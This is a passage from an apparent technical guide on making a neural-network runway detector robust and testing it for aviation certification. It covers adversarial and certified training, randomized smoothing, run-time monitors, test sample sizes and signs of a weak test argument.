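A reviewer should also be suspicious if the file records only one training run. Developers rarely get an acceptable model at the first attempt, so they probably left out other runs. The omission matters because they may have chosen the final model for a lucky score on the same data that they present as an independent test.

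The same goes for a development log without failures. Training involves a lot of trial and error, so such a log was probably written after the fact.

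## Designing robustness into the model and the system around it

Before training the detector, the runway company also has to decide how to make it robust. It can alter the training images, change the quantity that training minimises, or restrict the structure of the network. It can also surround the detector with equipment that limits the harm when the detector fails. These decisions affect what anyone can prove later, because a proof program that fails on one network may succeed on another of the same size.

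### Training on altered images

The cheapest option is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. The company might blend grey into a clear photograph to imitate haze, paint raindrops over it or fade the runway markings. Augmentation can also break accidental patterns, such as the snow behind the bears. The National Academies suggest altering backgrounds and other irrelevant parts of the images so that the model does not learn them.

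Augmentation suits natural degradations such as haze because engineers can make the haze as thick as the claim requires. But the simulated degradation has to be realistic, and engineers have to check the labels. If the haze hides the runway completely and the label still marks it, the detector learns to predict where runways usually are. Augmentation also doesn't guarantee robustness. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that heavy augmentation may make a model hard to fool without giving anyone a way to prove it.

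Adversarial training searches for the most harmful alterations instead of choosing them in advance. Its objective is

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

The loss L grows as the model's output gets further from the correct answer y. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any altered image x′ within distance ε of the original x can produce. E averages this worst-case loss over the data, and the outer minimum adjusts the model's weights θ to make the average as small as possible. Adversarial training differs from ordinary training in computing the loss on x′ instead of x.

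Finding the exact worst image is too slow, so developers approximate it with a search called projected gradient descent. The search calculates which change to each pixel would raise the loss, takes a small step in that direction, and pulls back any pixel that exceeds the budget. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) uses ten steps per image, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual. The search may still miss a worse image, so adversarial training minimises an underestimate of the true worst-case loss.

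### Training on interval bounds

Certified training uses an overestimate instead. The most successful methods rely on interval bound propagation, which replaces each pixel with the range of values it could take and calculates the resulting range for every neuron. Suppose two pixels have brightness 100 and 60, each may change by up to 2, and a neuron computes twice the first minus three times the second. Its value for the original image is 20, and its range is 10 to 30. The calculation continues through the network to the final scores. If the correct class still has the highest score in the worst case, the model is provably robust on that image.

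Interval arithmetic often gives ranges that are much too wide because it ignores how the values of different neurons depend on each other. Suppose two neurons copy the same pixel, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0. But if the pixel can be anywhere from 98 to 102, interval arithmetic gives a range of −4 to 4, because it allows one copy to be 98 while the other is 102.

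The true worst case therefore lies between the two estimates:

loss on the image the search found ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss from the interval bounds

Surprisingly, the loose intervals have trained better networks than tighter bounds have. De Palma attributes this to their relative smoothness, which makes them easier to optimise. Recent methods mix the two estimates and adjust the balance. De Palma gave the interval bounds a weight of 1% when each pixel could change by 2 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, and 50% when it could change by 8 steps.

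### Limiting the network's sensitivity

Developers can also build a limit on sensitivity into the network itself. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance d never moves its output by more than L × d. For a classifier that gives each class a score, Brau and colleagues state the resulting guarantee. In Euclidean distance, the predicted class cannot change within the radius

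R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L)

If the two scores are 3.1 and 1.7 and L is 1, the radius is about 0.99. The network calculates the scores anyway, so the guarantee requires almost no extra computation.

Most ordinary networks have a Lipschitz constant, but nobody knows its exact value. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives an upper bound. With ten layers that each have a constant of 3, this bound is 59,049, and the guaranteed radius shrinks to almost zero. Designers therefore keep each layer's constant at 1, often by using matrices that rotate or reflect their input without stretching it.

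This restriction makes the networks harder to train well. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report in *LipNeXt* that earlier ones often failed to fit even fairly small datasets, and that most had no more than 32 million parameters. They scaled a new design up to between one and two billion parameters and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz-limited models. Their design leaves out attention, the central mechanism of transformer models, because attention's sensitivity is hard to limit.

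Brau and colleagues' formula guarantees that the model's output is stable, but not that it is correct. If the model classifies a motorway as a runway with high confidence, the formula shows only that it will make the same mistake for every similar image.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with almost any existing classifier. The computer makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes a majority vote. Two similar images produce largely overlapping collections of noisy copies, so the vote cannot change abruptly from one to the other. A formula that Cohen and colleagues published in 2019 gives the radius within which the winner stays the same:

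R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p, which must be above one half, is the probability that the model picks the winning class on a random noisy copy. Φ⁻¹ converts p into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 0.99 becomes about 2.33.

The formula is exact, but developers have to estimate p from a sample, because calculating it exactly would mean running the model on every possible pattern of noise. The guarantee is therefore statistical, and they use a cautious lower limit for p. If the model gives the same answer on all of 1,000 noisy copies, they can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993. With σ = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the radius is then 0.62. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius rises to 0.95, an increase of about half for a hundred times as much computation. There is still up to a 1 in 1,000 chance that the sample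 was misleading.

The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original model, so the aircraft would have to carry out the vote in flight. Its computer would have to run the network 10,000 times a second to certify ten frames a second with 1,000 copies of each. The radius is also small for a large picture. If a change as large as the radius, 0.62, is spread evenly over a million colour pixels, each brightness value changes by less than a tenth of a step on the 0 to 255 scale.

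### Results on one benchmark

Researchers usually compare these methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes and frogs. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still classifies correctly after programs have searched for alterations that cause errors. Certified accuracy is the share it classifies correctly with a proof that no alteration within the budget can change the answer.

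In the table, each pixel may change by up to 8 brightness steps. The top two rows come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, a standard group of four attacks. The other rows come from De Palma, including the score for SortNet, an earlier Lipschitz-limited network.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large network, ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0% |
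| Larger network, adversarial training (top of the leaderboard) | 93.7% | 73.7% | Not reported |
| Seven-layer network, adversarial training | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| Seven-layer network, certified training | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.5% |
| SortNet, Lipschitz-limited | 54.8% | Not reported | 40.4% |

Randomized smoothing is missing because it works best with Euclidean distance, so its scores are not comparable.

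Adversarial training has improved a great deal since 2018, when a model from the paper that introduced the min-max objective kept 44% accuracy under attack. The model now at the top of the leaderboard was trained on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as in the original training set. But progress on the leaderboard has slowed. Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the leaderboard's newest models date from 2024. Scores can also fall when someone finds a stronger attack. One model's score of 75.3% in the standard test would have put it first, but stronger attacks cut its score to 73.1%.

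The first two rows understate how much clean accuracy is lost through adversarial training. They differ by only about one point, but the second model is much bigger and was trained on far more data. The best ordinary models reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10, so the leader makes more than twelve times as many mistakes on unaltered images as they do. Bunzel compared 184 adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same or similar architecture. The adversarially trained models were less accurate on clean images by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at this budget, and 8.5 points on ImageNet at half the budget. Across all the benchmarks, about half of the comparisons used a related architecture because nobody had published a score for the exact one, but every ImageNet comparison used the exact architecture.

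### The price of a proof

De Palma's two seven-layer networks show the central trade-off most clearly, because they have the same architecture. One, trained adversarially, withstood the attacks on 41.6% of the test images. De Palma then ran a proof program for up to ten minutes on each of the first 500 images, but it did not prove the network robust on any of them. A failed proof leaves robustness unknown, so the true share of images on which this network is robust could be anywhere from 0% to about 42%. The other network, which had certified training, must be robust on between 35.5% and 36.8% of the images.

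The narrower range reduced clean accuracy by 23 points. The certified network also did slightly worse under attack, so the other network is the better choice for someone who cares only about known attacks. The trade-off is much better with a budget of 2 steps, where certified training reduced clean accuracy from 88.2% to 81.6% but raised certified accuracy from about 1% to 65%.

Adversarially trained networks are hard to verify because their training uses only the outputs for the images that the search finds, and does little to keep the network's internal values within narrow ranges. Many neurons may switch on for some images in the neighbourhood and off for others. The proof program may have to check both cases for each of these neurons, and thirty of them can produce a billion combinations.

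Certified training narrows the ranges, which leaves fewer cases to consider. But it also penalises the network for combinations of internal values that no image could produce, like the pixel that was 98 and 102 at once. Keeping the weights small is an easy way to narrow the ranges, and it makes the network less sensitive to useful detail as well as to harmful changes.

De Palma had already tried to soften this trade-off in the certified network by training it partly to imitate the internal features of the adversarially trained network. Averaged over six runs, this raised clean accuracy by 1.8 points and certified accuracy by 0.9 points at the 2-step budget. At 8 steps, clean accuracy rose by about one point and certified accuracy hardly changed.

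Other work suggests that progress at the larger budget has stalled. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) carefully retuned four methods, including the original interval method. At 8 steps, all four reached about 34% or 35% certified accuracy, which suggests that some of the newer methods' apparent advantage came from better tuning. SortNet reached 40.4%, so the limit may lie in the type of network those four methods train rather than in certification itself.

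Even these figures overstate how often a proof would succeed on new images, because researchers in this field commonly tune their methods on the test images, as De Palma did. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, the results at 2 steps were worse for every method.

Certification reduces accuracy even more on harder images. On a version of ImageNet shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, with changes limited to a single brightness step, De Palma's certified network had a clean accuracy of 28% and a certified accuracy of 14%. Accuracy on small photographs of animals and vehicles does not predict how well a detector finds runways, but a company that can tolerate only one miss in a thousand approaches can accept little loss of accuracy.

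The company would also gain little from certification, because most of the changes its claim covers, such as haze and low sun, alter pixels by far more than 8 steps. Augmentation is better suited to those changes, and tests can show whether it worked. Adversarial or certified training could help with camera noise. Certified training makes more sense for a small network that processes a few sensor readings, because engineers can state the whole range of possible inputs and a proof could cover it.

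### A monitor and a fallback

None of these methods makes the detector perfect, so the company also has to plan for detector failures. A run-time monitor is a separate component that watches the model in operation and triggers a safe fallback when a limit is crossed. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 project, lists this approach among the ways to reduce risk, under the name run-time assurance, and calls for more research on real-time monitoring.

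For the runway detector, a simple monitor could use satellite navigation and an airport database to calculate where the runway should appear in the picture. If the detector's marking is too far from that position, the monitor removes it from the display and warns the crew. It also warns them if there is no marking. In either case, the crew continue as they would in an aircraft without the detector.

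With the monitor, much of the company's case rests on a short program that does some geometry and compares two positions, rather than on the behaviour of a network with perhaps millions of weights. An auditor can trace each requirement of that program to particular lines of code, and structural coverage is again a meaningful measure of how thoroughly the code has been tested. The detector still has to work reasonably well, but its failures matter less if the monitor catches them.

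In exchange, the company must show that the position and the database are accurate, that the warning appears in time, that the crew can manage without the marking, and that the monitor's limit corresponds to the actual danger. A simple check can still fail to match the real situation, as the A320's braking logic did at Warsaw.

The monitor also requires a change to the claim. It can support the claim that, in at most 1 approach in 1,000, the detector misses the runway and the crew receives no warning. It cannot reduce the number of misses, because a warning does not supply the missing marking.

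Suppose that the detector misses the runway in 1 approach in 100 and that the monitor catches 90% of those misses. In 10,000 approaches there are 100 misses, the monitor catches 90, and 10 get through. As a formula,

P(miss without warning) = P(miss) × P(no warning, given a miss) = 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001

The result is 1 in 1,000 only if the company measured the 90% on the detector's actual misses. Faults made by switching the detector off or moving its markings at random are easy to produce, but the monitor may catch them more easily than real ones. Collecting 100 real misses would take about 10,000 approaches, flown or replayed from recordings.

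False warnings matter too. If the monitor also gave a warning on 5% of the 9,900 approaches without a miss, it would produce 495 false warnings and only 90 true ones, and the crew would soon learn to ignore it.

### When the monitor and the model fail together

Suppose the company uses a second neural network as the monitor, trained on pictures from the same camera. It catches 95% of ordinary misses but only half of the misses in low sun, where glare affects both networks. If 60 of the 100 misses happen in low sun, the monitor catches 30 of them and 38 of the other 40. The remaining 32 get through, which is about 1 approach in 300. A test with mostly ordinary misses would not have revealed this problem.

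The experiment by D'Amour and colleagues shows how often similar networks can fail together. Their copies of ResNet-50, which differed only in the random seed, were right on about 26% of the ObjectNet images. On average, two copies gave the same answer on 49% of the images. Both can have been right on at most 26%, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 23%. A monitor that compared the two copies would therefore have missed at least three in ten of the errors.

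A learned monitor also recreates the problem it was meant to solve, because someone must now justify trusting a second network. The National Academies recommend that each learned component have a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is unlike the training data. They also explain that such detectors are unreliable because a network learns only the features it needs for its training task. If a new kind of object differs from familiar ones in some other respect, the network may represent it as something familiar, and the detector will not raise an alarm.

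Testing a novelty detector is also hard. Engineers who collect new kinds of examples will usually want to train on them, after which the examples are no longer new. They can hold some back for testing, but the result is useful only if future surprises resemble those examples, which nobody can know in advance. Learned monitors may still catch many failures, but the company should give them less credit than it could give a simple geometric check.

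### Different sensors and limited authority

Redundancy works best when the sensors rely on different physical effects. Suppose the company adds an infrared camera with its own detector, and each of the two systems misses the runway in 1 approach in 100. If their failures were independent, both would miss it in 1 approach in 10,000. But if both cameras look through the same window and dirt blocks it on 1 approach in 500, the pair will fail together at least that often. Separate windows would then reduce joint failures more than a better network would. A monitor based on satellite navigation avoids the problem because it does not need an image of the runway, though it can fail in other ways, such as through jamming or an outdated database.

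The rule for combining the sensors matters too. A display that marks a runway whenever either system finds one will miss fewer runways, but show more false markings, than one that requires both to agree. Developers sometimes train a further network to combine the sensors. The National Academies describe a typical self-driving car in which eight vision components feed modules that may also be learned. If the ordinary camera was nearly always right in the training data, a network trained to combine the sensors might give almost no weight to the infrared camera, even on the rare approaches where it is needed.

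The company can also limit what the detector is allowed to do. It can tolerate 1 miss in 1,000 approaches because an advisory display has little authority. The National Academies recommend that a system act more cautiously when it is less certain. For instance, a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and try again. This requires the model's reported confidence to be accurate, so that the model is right 99% of the time when it reports 99% confidence. Engineers can adjust the reported confidence using test data, but it may become inaccurate again if conditions change.

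A fixed limit does not depend on the model's confidence. If the company later wanted the detector to help steer the aircraft, conventional software could restrict it to small corrections and disconnect it below a certain height. A wrong output could then do only limited harm, and engineers could verify the restriction without analysing the network. But the detector could no longer help just before touchdown, when accurate steering matters most.

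## Testing the finished model

Once the runway company has chosen its final detector and stopped changing it, it can test the claim directly. It needs recordings of approaches that played no part in development and a reliable record of where the runway was in each one. Before the test, it also needs to write down how many approaches it will use and how many misses it will accept.

### How many approaches the claim needs

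Suppose the detector misses the runway with probability p on each approach, regardless of what happened on the others. The chance of getting through n approaches without a miss is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The company wants any detector worse than 1 in 1,000 to have at most a 5% chance of passing, so it sets p to 0.001 and looks for the smallest n that satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), or 2,994.2. The company therefore needs 2,995 approaches without a miss. For small p, 3/p is a good approximation of the number needed.

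A plan that tolerates one miss must also count the ways of getting exactly one:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

A plan that tolerates one miss takes about 4,740 approaches, and a plan that tolerates two takes about 6,300. The longer plans are less likely to reject a good detector.

| True miss rate | Chance of no misses in 2,995 approaches | Chance of at most one miss in 4,740 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 5% |
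| 1 in 3,000 | 37% | 53% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 92% |

A detector three times better than the claim would be more likely to fail the shorter test than to pass it. The company should therefore aim for a detector that is much better than 1 in 1,000, or budget for a longer test.

The testers also have to choose their plan in advance. Suppose they start with 2,995 approaches, see one miss, and then extend the test to 4,740. A detector that misses exactly 1 in 1,000 can now pass with either no misses in the first 2,995 approaches or only one in all 4,740, so its total chance of passing is about 7.6% instead of 5%.

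The calculation assumes that somebody notices every miss. If the people or programs that check the results overlook one miss in five, a detector that misses 1 in 1,000 will appear to miss 1 in 1,250. The company would then need 3,744 approaches with no recorded misses.

### Why video frames are not separate tests

A company with only 100 recorded approaches might be tempted to take 30 frames from each and report 3,000 tests. But frames from one approach are so alike that their errors tend to occur together. Statisticians correct for this with the formula

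effective sample size = total frames / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of frames per approach and ρ is the correlation between errors in frames from the same approach. If ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, and the 3,000 frames are worth about 194 independent ones. With no errors, they would support a claim of roughly 1 wrong frame in 65, instead of 1 in 1,000. That would still be a claim about frames, whereas the company's claim concerns approaches.

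Whole approaches can be correlated too. Suppose the company records 3,000 approaches, 100 at each of 30 airports. If the correlation between approaches to the same airport is just 0.01, the divisor is 1.99, and the 3,000 approaches provide only as much evidence as about 1,500 independent ones. Visiting more airports would help more than flying extra approaches at the same ones. The company cannot estimate this correlation from a test in which the detector misses nothing, so it needs data from earlier versions of the detector or a cautious assumption.

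### How often each condition occurs

The test approaches have to resemble the ones that pilots will fly. Engineers call the description of how often each input or condition occurs in use the operational profile. Suppose the company tests 1,000 approaches in each of four conditions and gets these results:

| Condition | Share of approaches in service | Approaches tested | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
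| Clear | 80% | 1,000 | 0 |
| Haze | 15% | 1,000 | 1 |
| Rain on the lens | 4% | 1,000 | 4 |
| Low sun | 1% | 1,000 | 20 |

The raw miss rate is 25 in 4,000, or 1 in 160. Weighting the miss rate in each condition by that condition's share in service gives 0.00015 for haze, 0.00016 for rain and 0.0002 for low sun, which add up to about 1 miss in 2,000 approaches. If an airline flies mostly in the evening, so that low sun accounts for 10% of its approaches and clear conditions for 71%, the same detector will miss about 1 in 430. The claim would then fail for this airline, even though it would hold for the average operator.

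Even for the average operator, these results don't support the claim with 95% confidence. A thousand approaches in clear conditions without a miss rule out only miss rates above about 3 in 1,000. Since 80% of all approaches are in clear conditions, misses there could contribute up to 2.4 in 1,000 to the overall rate, more than twice the limit. To support the overall figure, the company should test mostly in common conditions. It needs extra tests in low sun if it wants to set a separate limit there.

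Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extend this weighting to very small regions of the input space. They estimate the probability that a classifier gets the next random input wrong. Their model divides the possible inputs into cells and calculates

λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ

where Opᵢ is the probability that an input in service falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the classifier gets wrong. The first quantity comes from the operational profile and the second from a test of local robustness, in which a program makes many random small changes to an input and counts the errors.

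Each cell has to be small enough that every input in it has the same correct answer. Dong and colleagues estimate the safe size from the smallest distance between two examples with different labels. They then fit a smooth curve to the data to estimate how likely an input is to fall in each cell, test the classifier inside the cells, and add up the weighted results along with their uncertainties.

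Dong and colleagues first tried this on a toy problem with points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. They estimated an error rate of 0.49%. This was higher than the 0.30% they got by giving every cell equal weight, because the classifier's mistakes clustered where inputs were common. Ordinary testing had given an error rate of 1.8%. They attribute the lower figures to the classifier's robustness, but their method of labelling may also have contributed. When a cell contains no labelled data, they take the classifier's majority answer as correct, so if the classifier is wrong throughout that cell, they count no errors there.

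Photographs have far too many possible cells to test them all. For a simulated underwater robot, Dong and colleagues compressed each image from 196,608 numbers to 8, estimated the profile from those, and tested a random sample of cells. In most of their experiments, adversarial training lowered the estimated error rate. But for a wheeled robot that recognised traffic signs, it reduced average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. The results suggested that this loss could outweigh the gain in robustness, in which case a test of robustness alone would have favoured the less reliable model.

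The method makes seven assumptions, including that the data match the operational profile and that the errors in the estimates are independent. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that developers often collect balanced data instead, and that independence is hard to justify. Their method covers only classification, so the runway company would need a different measure for markings in the wrong place. For now, the company is probably better off counting misses over whole approaches, which requires fewer assumptions.

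### Failures too rare to test for

The zero-failure rule becomes impractical when the tolerable failure rate is very low. For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the chance of t hours without a failure is e^(−t/1,000,000,000). This drops to 5% when t reaches about three billion hours, or 342,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years to collect the evidence, with no failures and no changes to the software.

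Butler and Finelli examined the possible ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). One was to find and fix bugs while tracking how quickly the program improves, then extrapolate. They applied this method to data from six programs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding just the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing.

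Another approach was to run three separately written programs and use the majority output. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in ten billion hours. But if they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably show no joint failure, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program, joint failures were much more common than independence would predict.

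Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion. They also found that evidence about the development process could not fill the gap, because a few past successes with a method are weak evidence that its next product will meet an extreme target. They still thought the target was reasonable. At one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of a single such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

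Aviation standards dealt with the problem by omitting the number and setting out good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini quote the 1985 edition of the software standard, which explains that the available methods for estimating error probabilities "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed" to the level required. They objected that good development practice provides far less assurance than is needed, and suggested designing the surrounding system so that it does not need extreme reliability from the software. The runway company has done this by making its display advisory.

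Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found that their original message still held. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but doubts about the simulator and the program that judges the results mattered more in longer tests. The two authors also said that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the budget, and denied having set a fixed limit such as 1 in 10,000.

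Some standards do recommend quantitative evidence. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, though it recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that developers can measure reliability in at least some cases, and that in those cases developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Developers can measure the runway detector's reliability, for example, because its threshold is 1 in 1,000.

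### What driverless mileage can show

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the zero-failure rule to self-driving cars. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet's death rate is no higher, its operator would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

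Companies now operate much larger fleets. Kusano and colleagues (2025), of the driverless taxi company Waymo, compared crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Injury crashes are common enough that this mileage supports a strong claim about them.

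Deaths are much rarer, so even 56.7 million miles without a death could only rule out death rates above 5.3 per 100 million miles, about five times the human figure. Waymo has driven much further since, but the required distance rises to 435 million miles after one death and 578 million after two. The fleet's software also changes and its cars enter new cities, so miles from an early version in Phoenix are weaker evidence about a later version in a snowy city. Anyone who pools miles from both has to argue that the changes did not make the cars less safe.

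### Testing particular conditions

Random sampling from the operational profile rarely produces enough difficult cases to reveal what makes the detector fail. Corruption tests add a simulated degradation at increasing levels. The company could take 300 clear approaches, add ten levels of haze to each, and plot the miss rate against visibility. The plot would show whether performance declines gradually or drops sharply at a certain point. The test would still contain only 300 independent approaches, not 3,000, and the company would need real hazy approaches to check that the simulation was realistic.

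Scenario tests start from a list of situations instead. The National Academies recommend dividing the operational domain into scenarios, such as a car turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and measuring the error rate in each. Scenarios where errors have worse consequences get stricter limits on the error rate. For the runway detector, the scenarios might include two parallel runways, or a wet runway with the sun behind it.

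Engineers can generate further cases automatically. Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, review several ways to do this:

- Metamorphic testing checks how the output should change when the input changes. If a program shifts the picture ten pixels to the left, the runway marking should move ten pixels too. Nobody has to label the new picture. But a detector that marks a motorway as a runway could pass, as long as its marking moves correctly.
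- Differential testing gives the same input to several models and investigates any disagreement. It cannot find mistakes that all of them share.
- Combinatorial testing covers every combination of a chosen number of conditions. Studies of conventional software found that combinations of six or fewer factors were enough to trigger most failures, though the tester still has to list the right factors.
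- Fuzz testing feeds the system random or unexpected inputs, which may reveal crashes and odd behaviour that a planned test would miss.

The detector may also give correct answers by relying on irrelevant parts of the picture, such as the background. The National Academies suggest testing for this by changing those parts. The company could erase the runway from a photograph and leave the approach lights and terminal buildings. If the detector still reports a runway, it has learned to rely on the surroundings and may fail at a small airfield without them.

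These tests are good at finding faults, but estimating the miss rate in service also requires an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs there. Without one, results on 10,000 generated images reveal little about how the component would perform on 10,000 real approaches. Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, therefore want an independent team to compare the test data with data sampled from the place of use.

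### Why a failed attack is not a proof

An attack-based test searches for a small change to an input that makes the model fail. Finding one proves that the model is not robust at that input, but a harmful change may still exist even if the search finds none.

Most searches move step by step, like the one in adversarial training, and they can get stuck. For example, if a network rounds its inputs, a tiny change may have no effect, so the search has no direction to follow. A slightly larger change could still cause a failure, and another starting point, more steps or a method designed for that network might find it. The leaderboard model lost about two points of accuracy to stronger attacks because they found failures that the standard attacks had missed.

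Random testing around an image gives statistical evidence. If 3,000 random patterns of camera noise cause no error, then by the zero-failure rule we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such patterns do. A deliberate search might still find a pattern that causes an error. Which test matters more depends on the threat. Ordinary camera noise will almost never produce a pattern that occurs once in a trillion, but an attacker who can alter the video signal could find that pattern and use it repeatedly.

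Dong and colleagues criticise attack-based measures because finding one harmful change does not show how common such changes are, and most practical applications can tolerate some risk. For a detector that faces accidents rather than attackers, they prefer to measure the proportion of inputs that fail. A company that faces attackers should also measure the worst case.

Testers who report an attack result should therefore state how large a change the attacker could make, how much computation the search used, and whether it had access to the network's weights. Smith and colleagues also want testers to consider simpler ways to subvert a model, such as replacing the saved file or editing the model's alarm threshold. Someone with access to the aircraft's computer would have little reason to calculate subtle pixel changes.

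### Generalisation bounds in practice

A generalisation bound offers a more theoretical way to get from test results to performance in service. The version based on the flexibility of the model was useless for large networks, but a much simpler one applies to any model and a fresh test set. With probability 1 − δ, the error rate in service exceeds the rate in n independent tests by no more than

√[ln(1/δ) / (2n)]

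For 2,995 approaches and δ = 0.05, the bound gives a margin of 2.2 percentage points. The zero-failure rule gave a limit of 0.1 points from the same test. The bound is looser because it has to hold for any error rate, while the zero-failure rule uses the fact that no misses occurred. The company would need about 1.5 million approaches to get a margin of 0.1 points from the bound, so it should use the rule. Both methods assume that the test approaches match those in service.

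The EU funded a two-year project, managed by EASA, to try out methods like these on real aviation tasks. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out and published their final report in May 2024. *MLEAP*, by Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, describes the project's three applications: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage on aircraft, and helping drones avoid collisions with other aircraft.

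The researchers obtained precise bounds for networks of moderate size, which gave them some confidence that the behaviour seen in testing would continue, but the bounds for deep networks were inconclusive. The bounds also behaved differently across architectures, so success with one network did not guarantee success with another. Belkacem and colleagues warn that some measures based on the size of a network's weights can indicate better generalisation where it is worse. They recommend supplementing the bounds with statistical tests, simulation and analysis of individual errors.

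They had similar trouble measuring whether data were complete and representative. They reviewed more than 80 references and tried many of the methods, but none could isolate even one of the factors they had identified, and all needed expert interpretation. The two goals also conflict, because rare cases have to be over-represented for the model to learn them, which makes the dataset less like normal operation.

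The project team had set a target of 95% accuracy for damage detection, but questioned in its report what that figure means without knowing how the errors are distributed. A system that misses one dent in twenty at random may be acceptable if inspectors look at each aircraft several times. If it misses every lightning strike on a certain kind of paint, repeated inspections with the same system will not help.

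### What nobody can check before deployment

Some parts of a test argument, most clearly those about novelty detectors, rest on assumptions about future events. The National Academies describe how an engineer might estimate a novelty detector's error rate. The engineer collects, say, 40 kinds of unusual object, trains the detector with 10 of them, then 20, then 30, and each time tests it on kinds left out of training. If the error rate falls steadily, the engineer can extend the curve to predict future performance.

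But the prediction depends on future surprises resembling the 40 known kinds, which for the runway detector might include construction vehicles, flooding and fallen trees.

A detector that checks whether the aircraft is inside the operational design domain has a similar weakness, because its test data must represent all the ways of leaving the domain. The National Academies consider the detector easier to evaluate and suggest that independent teams specify and collect the test data. If one team thinks of darkness and fog while another thinks of volcanic ash, each has missed something the other found. Agreement is more reassuring, but both teams could have overlooked the same condition.

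The National Academies formally found that the validity of learned components depends on assumptions "which cannot be checked prior to deployment". They add that current components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical methods give too little weight to rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance across the whole domain. They propose engineering the training data so that the component reaches a verified level of accuracy in every scenario. That would address only the rare conditions that somebody has listed. To address the others, the company has to monitor the detector in service and collect new data when something unexpected appears.

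### Signs of a weak test argument

The number of models the company tried on the test set matters as much as the final result. Suppose it tests ten candidate detectors, each with a true miss rate of exactly 1 runway in 1,000, and uses 2,995 fresh approaches for each. Each detector has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. If the report mentions only one that passed, that detector appears to have met the claim with 95% confidence. Using the same approaches for all ten makes the exact figure harder to calculate but does not remove the problem. A reviewer should ask for every result on the test set, including those for abandoned models.

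An average can also include very little evidence about rare conditions. If low sun affects 1% of approaches, a test of 3,000 will include about 30 of them. Even if the detector finds the runway in all 30, its true miss rate in low sun could be as high as 9.5%. To show a miss rate below 1 in 100 in low sun, the company would need 299 such approaches without a miss. The report should therefore give the number of approaches and misses for each condition.

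Finally, a reviewer should compare the dates of the test plan and the results. Suppose the detector misses the runway four times in 3,000 approaches, and the company then changes the definition of a miss from two seconds without a marking to three, which removes two of the misses. The company also excludes a third because visibility was below the 5 km limit, without checking visibility on the approaches that went well. The company made both decisions knowing which misses they would remove, even though each may sound reasonable. If the original definition was wrong, the company should correct the plan and test the detector on new approaches.

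## Formally verifying the finished model

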